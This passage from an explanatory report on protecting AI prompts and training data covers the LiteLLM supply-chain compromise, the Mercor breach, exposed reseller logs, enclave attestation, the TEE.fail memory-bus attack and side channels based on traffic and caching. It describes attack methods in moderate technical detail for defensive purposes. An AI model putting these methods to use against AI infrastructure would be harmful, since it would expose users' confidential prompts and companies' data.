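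The gateway reduces the number of copies of each provider's key, and a thief who takes over one of Larkfield's applications gets only a gateway key, which Larkfield can cancel. But the gateway holds the keys to all three providers, so a thief who takes it over gets all of them.

The gateway can also read every prompt. Each application encrypts its connection to the gateway, but the gateway has to decrypt the request to translate it for the chosen provider, then encrypt it again before sending it on. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* warns that whoever operates such a service can see prompts in full and could leak or sell them. The operator is Larkfield itself if it runs LiteLLM on its own machines, or the reseller if it buys access through one.

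### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Security researchers attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy as a safety check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses that let the attackers in. The build system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need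 them.

On 24 March the attackers used stolen credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. Neither came from LiteLLM's public source code, which the attackers had not changed.

The malicious code in the first version ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even during installation, so a company could lose credentials from a machine that never used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where many companies keep their provider keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also tried to install a hidden program that would let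 the attackers return.

FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident, when a bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. An add-on running inside the Cursor editor had installed LiteLLM without the engineer asking for it. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for longer.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up, *LiteLLM Hack*, counted 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because it removed the versions itself and received the first warning 79 minutes after the upload, so it could hardly have removed them within 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) also puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first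 version appeared.

The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Accounts also differ on the date. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the malicious versions to 27 March, but that was when the same campaign reached another Python package, Telnyx.

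### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data and judge models' answers. On 31 March it became the first company to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach of its systems, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

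Mercor told affected experts on 25 June, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had given an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in the notice, apparently confusing it with Trivy, but its dates are consistent with PyPI's. The intruder still had access days after PyPI had removed the malicious versions, because removing a package does not revoke the credentials it has already stolen.

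Mercor (2026) said publicly that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. It also said the breach had a limited impact on customer data and did not affect employee data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claims to have taken far more, about four terabytes in total. It says this includes 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database, and that most of the rest is identity documents and recordings of video interviews. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, although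 researchers think TeamPCP has begun working with the gang.

The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they can't establish how much. Four terabytes is possible, since copying that much over six days takes an average of about 62 megabits a second, which is modest for a cloud service. But Mercor gave no total in its notice, and an extortion gang has good reason to exaggerate.

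The claims about how many people were affected are easier to reconcile. A lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. The data may include their names and Social Security numbers. That would be less than 1% of Mercor's experts, so Mercor could still call it a very limited subset. The loss is still serious for those people, because they can't replace their face or employment history as they could a password.

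### What a rival would want from a data supplier

A rival AI developer would be more interested in the training methods of Mercor's customers than in contractors' Social Security numbers. These methods include how the customers choose their data, what they ask experts to write and how they tell the experts to judge the results. The Next Web argues that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it.

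A developer that wants its model to give better medical advice might have a doctor write a difficult case, a good answer and a list of points for grading other answers. A rival that obtains all three can train its own model on the answer and use the grading points for reinforcement learning.

The instructions to the doctors could be just as revealing. If doctors must mark down any answer that recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease, the developer has probably found that its model makes this mistake. A rival can then check its own model for the same mistake without paying for the research that uncovered it.

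The size of a theft is a poor guide to its value for AI training, because such data can be expensive and still take up little space. If 10,000 tasks each take an expert three hours at $100 an hour, they cost $3 million to write. At 2,000 tokens each, they take up about 80 megabytes, or 1/50,000 of what Lapsus$ says it took.

Stolen instructions also lose value as models improve. A task designed around one model's weaknesses may teach another model little, and a rival with enough money can hire its own doctors. A rival could probably gain the most from tasks a developer had kept back for testing, since training on them would improve its test scores without necessarily improving its model. Nolan described as unconfirmed the reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and secret projects, and Mercor's later statement about limited customer impact does not establish what the intruder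 saw.

### How Mercor's customers responded

A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and said it was investigating (Bindley, 2026, in *USA*, an extract from The Wall Street Journal). Teiss later reported that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review. OpenAI also investigated but did not pause its projects. Anthropic declined to comment.

The breach does not seem to have deterred investors. In July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The article still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. They may have stayed because they found they had lost little, or because a supplier with so many experts was hard to replace.

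By late April contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. In some, they object to how much data Mercor collected, including screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims. Mercor had explained the limited impact on customers by saying that many of them have experts work on the customers' own platforms. If the claims are right, that explanation is weaker, because a screenshot of an expert at work could show the task and its instructions, leaving Mercor with a copy.

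### The open bucket at 302.ai

302.ai sells access to many companies' models through a single account. In October 2026 it came to light that one of its storage buckets had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that anyone accessed them maliciously.

Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but a single log can contain a long conversation with a contract or a program pasted into it. Customers could not have prevented the exposure by choosing a careful model provider, because the open bucket belonged to the intermediary. No access has been confirmed, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as with DeepSeek's open database, the owner may not have recorded who read the files.

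Another intermediary, the app Chat & Ask AI, exposed far more. It connects users to several companies' models, and it left 300 million messages from more than 25 million users accessible to outsiders, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI chat app leaked millions of users private conversations*. Its storage settings let almost anyone register as a user and read everyone's files. The researcher who found the fault examined a sample of a million messages. The sample included complete chat histories and the times of each chat, which would make it easier to identify the users.

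A simple setting that blocks public access would probably have protected 302.ai's bucket. A company can apply it to every bucket in an account, so that engineers cannot make a new bucket public by mistake. Buckets that need to be public, such as those that serve images to a website, should be in a separate account with no customer data.

### Whether cheap resellers sell their users' prompts

The exposures at 302.ai and Chat & Ask AI seem to have been accidents, but some resellers are accused of collecting prompts on purpose. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated Chinese services that sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off by using*, Qian found that they keep prices down by using stolen credentials, secretly substituting cheaper models, and harvesting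 prompts and answers to sell as training data.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also reports that proxy services sell their logs. It cites a test by CISPA, a German security research centre, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through proxies, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. This is good evidence that some resellers deceive customers about which model they are using, but it doesn't directly show whether they sell customers' prompts.

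The evidence for harvesting is weaker than the evidence for substitution, because customers can test a model's answers but cannot see what happens to the logs. Okta argues mainly from incentives. Willison (2026) summarised a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that some buyers of cheap access were collecting data for distillation, but those buyers may only have been saving answers to their own questions. The most specific allegation against an operator is still Anthropic's, about MiniMax's proxy service, and Anthropic has not published its records.

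Prices also suggest that selling logs is usually a sideline. Anthropic's list price for output from its Opus models is $25 per million tokens, so a reseller charging 10% of that receives $2.50. To make up the difference honestly, it would have to sell the logs for $22.50 per million tokens, plus the cost of the prompts. It could sell the same log to several buyers, but using stolen keys or substituting cheaper models is an easier way to save money. But a company that wants to train its own model might be willing to subsidise the service, because its customers write realistic questions for it and pay part of the bill.

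Resellers can keep prompts, and some probably sell them. It is not known how many do, or who buys the logs. Larkfield should assume that anything it sends through an unusually cheap service may end up in someone else's training set.

### Pinned and verified packages

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made gateway image were unaffected because its packages were pinned, meaning that the exact version of each was specified. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimated from the downloads that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically.

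A lock file goes further by recording a checksum for each package, including dependencies of other packages. The installer rejects any file that does not match. This would have protected a developer whose lock file dated from before the attack, but not one who created a new lock file while the malicious versions were available, because it would have recorded the malicious file's checksum.

PyPI therefore also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours and the Telnyx ones within four, so even a one-day wait would have avoided both. However, waiting delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them. It also depends on somebody else finding the problem. Researchers scan new packages, but in this case a company that had installed one discovered the problem.

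Publishers can also make stolen credentials less useful. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, which ties uploads to an approved build process and issues a short-lived credential for each one. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the attack. Trusted Publishers would have blocked the direct upload with a stolen long-lived credential, but a malicious scanner running inside the approved process might have been able to request a new one. LiteLLM has adopted Trusted Publishers and addressed that weakness by running its security scans and its publishing in separate environments.

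### Credentials issued at run time

A gateway can request short-lived credentials instead of storing permanent keys in its environment variables. A credential stolen on 24 March would then have expired long before 30 March. Mercor did not disclose in its notice which credentials the intruder used, so it is uncertain whether short-lived ones would have shortened the breach.

The malicious LiteLLM code also tried to get fresh credentials by querying the cloud provider's metadata service and reading credentials stored in clusters. Short-lived credentials therefore work best if the company also rebuilds the infected machine and limits what each credential can do. Larkfield's gateway needs permission to send prompts, but it doesn't need access to the bucket of support conversations.

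If the service that issues the credentials fails, the gateway cannot reach any provider, and all five of Larkfield's applications stop. Some providers may accept only permanent keys. For those providers, Larkfield can give the gateway a separate key for each application, set a spending cap on each key and replace the keys regularly.

### Less logging and fewer intermediaries

A gateway can record the time, cost, model and length of each request without keeping the text. These records are enough to divide the bill between departments and notice a sudden rise in use. If 302.ai had kept only this information, its open bucket would have contained no conversations. Not keeping the text gives less protection against an attacker who takes over the gateway, because they can copy prompts as they pass through, but they cannot get prompts sent before the takeover.

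Without full logs, engineers are less able to investigate bad answers, so a company might turn on full logging for one application for a day and then delete the logs. The setting needs checking after every update, because a debugging option left on by mistake can restart full logging without anyone noticing.

If Larkfield buys access directly from the provider, it gets the provider's terms on retention and training and knows which model it is paying for. It can still run its own gateway, using keys from its own accounts. The main obstacle is price. A reseller that charges 10% of the list price turns a $10,000 monthly bill into $1,000, which can tempt a small company or an employee experimenting without approval. Developers in countries where a provider does not sell access may have no direct option.

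### Limits on what a data supplier may hold

AI developers can keep their tasks and instructions on their own platforms and give a supplier's experts access only while they work. Mercor says this arrangement limited the damage to its customers. However, the developer must build and guard a platform that thousands of outsiders can use, and the platform cannot stop an expert from photographing the screen. But one expert usually sees only a few hundred tasks, whereas a supplier's database may contain the tasks of several competing developers.

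If a supplier must hold the data, the contract can require it to keep each customer's projects in separate storage with separate credentials, and to delete them soon after delivery. The contract should also forbid screenshots of the customer's tasks, or at least limit them to a short retention period. Suppliers have legitimate reasons to object, because they use old work to settle pay disputes and to catch experts who submit poor answers or get a model to write them. A supplier could keep the experts' scores and hours for longer than the tasks.

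The same approach can protect the experts. Once Mercor has checked a person's identity, it may need a record of the check, but it has less reason to keep the passport scan. Tax and employment rules may require it to keep some documents for years, and it can store those separately, where the systems used for everyday project work cannot open them.

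## Apple's and Google's designs for prompts the provider cannot read

Like a gateway, a model provider has to decrypt the prompts it receives. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt while it crosses the network or sits on a disk, but not while the model is processing it. During that time the prompt is in memory as plain text (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*), where an administrator or intruder who controls the machine can read it. Zero data retention does not prevent this, and customers have to take the provider's word that it deletes the prompts.

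In principle, a provider could use homomorphic encryption to compute on prompts without decrypting them. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that does this at about 0.2 tokens a second, so Larkfield would wait 25 minutes for a 300-token letter. Apple and Google have instead built systems that decrypt the prompt on a machine that their own staff are not supposed to be able to inspect.

### Confidential computing and attestation

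Confidential computing means processing data in an enclave, an area of memory that is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The processor encrypts the enclave and blocks all other software from accessing it, including the software that manages the machine.

A customer cannot see whether a remote machine has an enclave, so the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the fingerprint together with the software's public encryption key. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of a trusted program, and encrypts the prompt with the key. Only the software in the enclave should then be able to decrypt the prompt.

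### One request through Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. It originally ran only on servers that Apple had built from its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the system handles a request, such as one to summarise a long email from a doctor.

The phone first requests a server from a load balancer, which distributes the work and returns a few servers that are likely to be free. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the request and sends a single-use credential that Apple cannot tie to a person. The request also goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.

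The phone then checks each server's certificate and attestation. Apple publishes the fingerprints of its server software in a public log and cannot remove an entry without detection. If a server's fingerprint is not in the log, the phone sends it no data. The phone encrypts the email so that only the servers that passed the check can read it. The relay and the load balancer forward the email but cannot decrypt it.

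One of the servers decrypts the email and runs the model. The server has no remote command line and no general logging system, so engineers cannot log in, even during an outage. Only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes the email after returning the summary. It also creates a new disk encryption key at every restart and does not save the old one, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

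Apple designed the system around five requirements:

| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Use the data only to answer the request, and keep none of it |
| Enforceable guarantees | Rely on technical limits instead of promises |
| No privileged runtime access | Give nobody a way around the protections, even in an emergency |
| Non-targetability | Make it impossible to go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system |
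| Verifiable transparency | Let outsiders inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it |

The fourth requirement is the least familiar. If each phone encrypts its request so that only 20 of 10,000 servers can decrypt it, an attacker who takes over one server could decrypt at most about one request in 500 and could not choose whose requests those were.

The fifth has a gap, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a program to publish it, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. Apple could not later deny having run the program, which should deter it from logging a malicious one. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, called the design "exceptional" and judged that homomorphic encryption could not yet do the same job.

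### Google's version and its outside review

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It gives Pixel 10 phones more timely suggestions and summarises recordings in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Like Apple, Google uses relays run by other companies, gives administrators no access to users' data, and discards the data when the session ends. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes running most of the work in enclaves on AMD processors and the model on hardened versions of Google's own AI chips.

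The two designs differ mainly in who checks the servers. The iPhone itself compares a server's attestation with the public log. A Pixel relies mainly on Google's internal systems, which give a server the keys and permissions it needs only after it has passed attestation. Google publishes fingerprints of the software, but at launch outsiders could not inspect the attestations without access to Google's systems.

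Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report 100 person-days of work, including 15 on the public report. They made 11 findings and rated none high or critical. Two of the three medium findings could let an attacker overload the service. The third was that someone inside Google might identify a user by matching the time a phone connected to the time a request arrived. Google replied that such matching is difficult because so many people use the system at once.

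The reviewers did not examine AMD's enclave platform or the phone apps. They also had to trust Google on some points. For example, Google demonstrated over a shared screen that a crashing program did not save its memory, and they could not confirm that only the three programs Google had named handled users' data.

The reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google makes the chips and runs the system that approves the servers, so it could approve a server that copies data out. The reviewers thought a court order was the most likely reason Google and a relay company would work together to identify a user. Under a preservation order like the one against OpenAI, Google would have no old prompts to keep, though a court might try to make it record new ones.

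### What a business could buy by late 2026

Larkfield's reply-drafting application cannot use either system, since both serve phone users. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs Cohere's models on machines reserved for one customer. Kerner reported that the company plans to publish the software so auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

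OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Smaller companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, were already selling it. Such providers handled at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

Price is a minor obstacle. Phala's page *Kimi K2.5* lists the open-weight model, running in an enclave, at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. If each of Larkfield's 4,000 daily conversations used 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the bill would be about $11 a day. The greater drawback is quality, because Larkfield would have to give up the strongest closed models until their makers offer something similar.

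It would also have to check that the protection was working. *Is private inference real yet?* tests providers' attestations automatically, and found none available for one Venice model. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter then cut off three providers, apparently including Phala. A prompt can also leak from software that handles it before it reaches an enclave, so this does not prove that anyone broke into one.

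For fine-tuning, the practical option was to rent a protected machine and train an open-weight model on it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that its three latest generations of AI chips can protect fine-tuning datasets and model weights as well as prompts. Google Cloud rents out such machines for inference and fine-tuning and promises "minimal performance impact". Because that promise comes from the seller, Larkfield should time a small job before moving a large one. Larkfield would also need engineers to run the training, which Bedrock otherwise does.

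Protecting the weights matters when the model's owner does not own the machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between the model's owner, the customer who supplies the data, and the company that provides the computers. It notes that a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data may count as the model's owner. Larkfield would then need to keep both its prompts and its weights secret from the cloud company.

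### Breaking an enclave for under $1,000

An enclave's data is encrypted when it travels between the processor and memory, but someone with physical access to the server can record that traffic. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe recording it with a device they connected between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

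The recording was useful because the chips the researchers attacked encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An attacker who works out what some of the encrypted values stand for can recognise them when they appear again. The researchers used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

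They could use this key to sign a false attestation for any machine, including one with no enclave. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, then ran a language-model application with no protection. A customer would have seen valid certificates and sent its prompts.

Intel (2025) says its protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. A remote criminal cannot open the server, but a data-centre employee or a government that controls the building can. An attacker can also use a key taken from one machine to make a fake one elsewhere appear genuine, so customers need to know where a machine is as well as what it is running. Some services now check that the hardware is in a known data centre or accept only processors on an approved list.

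Apple took similar precautions when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, where it uses Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential computing. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine it uses. For the components that could do the most harm, it requires proof rooted in hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to add a fake server. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during the summer preview.

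Attackers can also exploit the connection to an enclave. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that after a customer had checked a genuine server, an attacker could divert the customer to a compromised one, for which the customer then encrypted data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. Normally only the participants' devices can read an encrypted chat, but a cloud AI feature adds another machine that reads it. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that enclaves have not resolved this conflict.

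### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch network traffic may learn what a conversation is about without breaking into anything. Providers usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words in each piece, but not its size or the time it was sent.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. The software scored at least 97% for 17 of the models, on a scale where 100% is perfect.

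The researchers also estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, the software would find 5–20% of those conversations for 17 models, with no false alarms. The data don't fully support that projection, as the researchers partly acknowledge. If the software found 20% of the target conversations but wrongly flagged one in 11,716 ordinary ones, about four in five of its alerts would be false.

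A state might accept that error rate, because it can watch the same person for months and look for repeated alerts. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a government monitoring traffic at an internet provider, and warns of the danger to people under oppressive governments. An intelligence service could also train the software on questions about cracks in aircraft wings and look for engineers who ask them. It would learn who is working on the problem but would not get the text, so it could not collect training data this way.

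The researchers tested three defences, using models that were highly vulnerable to the attack:

| Defence | Attack's score before | Attack's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Mix in fake pieces | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Sending fake pieces doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but some other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think the random text that OpenAI and Microsoft add probably makes the attack impractical for now, but a better attack could change that. In *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, Schneier quotes a separate study of models that speed up their answers by guessing several tokens ahead. In that study, at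 a setting that makes answers less varied, an observer could tell more than 75% of the time which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

Enclaves do not prevent this, because the traffic has to leave them. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system added no padding, so an observer could infer the length of each request and answer. Larkfield can reduce the risk itself by having its application request each draft in one piece, so that an observer sees only the total size and the delay, but its staff would then wait a few seconds before seeing any text.

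### Fast answers that reveal another customer's prompt

Providers save computing power by caching, or temporarily storing, the results of processing a prompt. If another prompt begins with the same words, the model can skip processing them again and start answering sooner. When customers share a cache, one can learn something about another's prompts by timing the answers.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of those letters. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. Each test cost at most $8.44. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, including Fireworks, customers shared a cache. OpenAI shared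 a cache between customers in a product that converts text into numbers for searching, but its chat model shared one only within each customer's organisation.

An attacker can only check text they already have. A rival with a leaked copy of Larkfield's long standard instructions might confirm that somebody had recently sent them, but not who had sent them. With short prompts, using the timing worked no better than guessing. The researchers could not reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, partly because each guess is itself cached and can produce a fast answer later. They warn that it may be easier to fill in a blank in a known template, such as a patient's name on a standard form.

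At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, for example by no longer sharing caches between customers. This slows responses only slightly, because different customers rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. Employees of one company may still share a cache, so a company might set up a separate organisation account for very sensitive projects.

### A stolen key still opens the enclave

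Attestation lets a customer verify the server, but the server cannot use it to check whether the customer is honest. If a thief steals the key from Larkfield's application, the protected machine accepts it, reads the thief's prompts and encrypts the answers so that only the thief can read them.

An enclave also doesn't stop a model from repeating memorised passages, because the model's weights are the same as they would be anywhere else. The attestation would still be correct, since it covers the software but not what the model learned.

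Larkfield could partly protect its stored dataset by encrypting the file and releasing the key only to a machine with the right attestation, much as Google's system protects its front-end server's key. A thief who could read only the bucket would then get encrypted text. But the help desk would still hold the original conversations, and Larkfield's staff would need a readable copy to prepare the dataset.

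Hiding prompts from the provider, like deleting logs, leaves investigators with less evidence of misuse. Google partly compensates by running its filters inside protected machines, where they can still block an answer containing copyrighted text, and by limiting how many requests each device can make.
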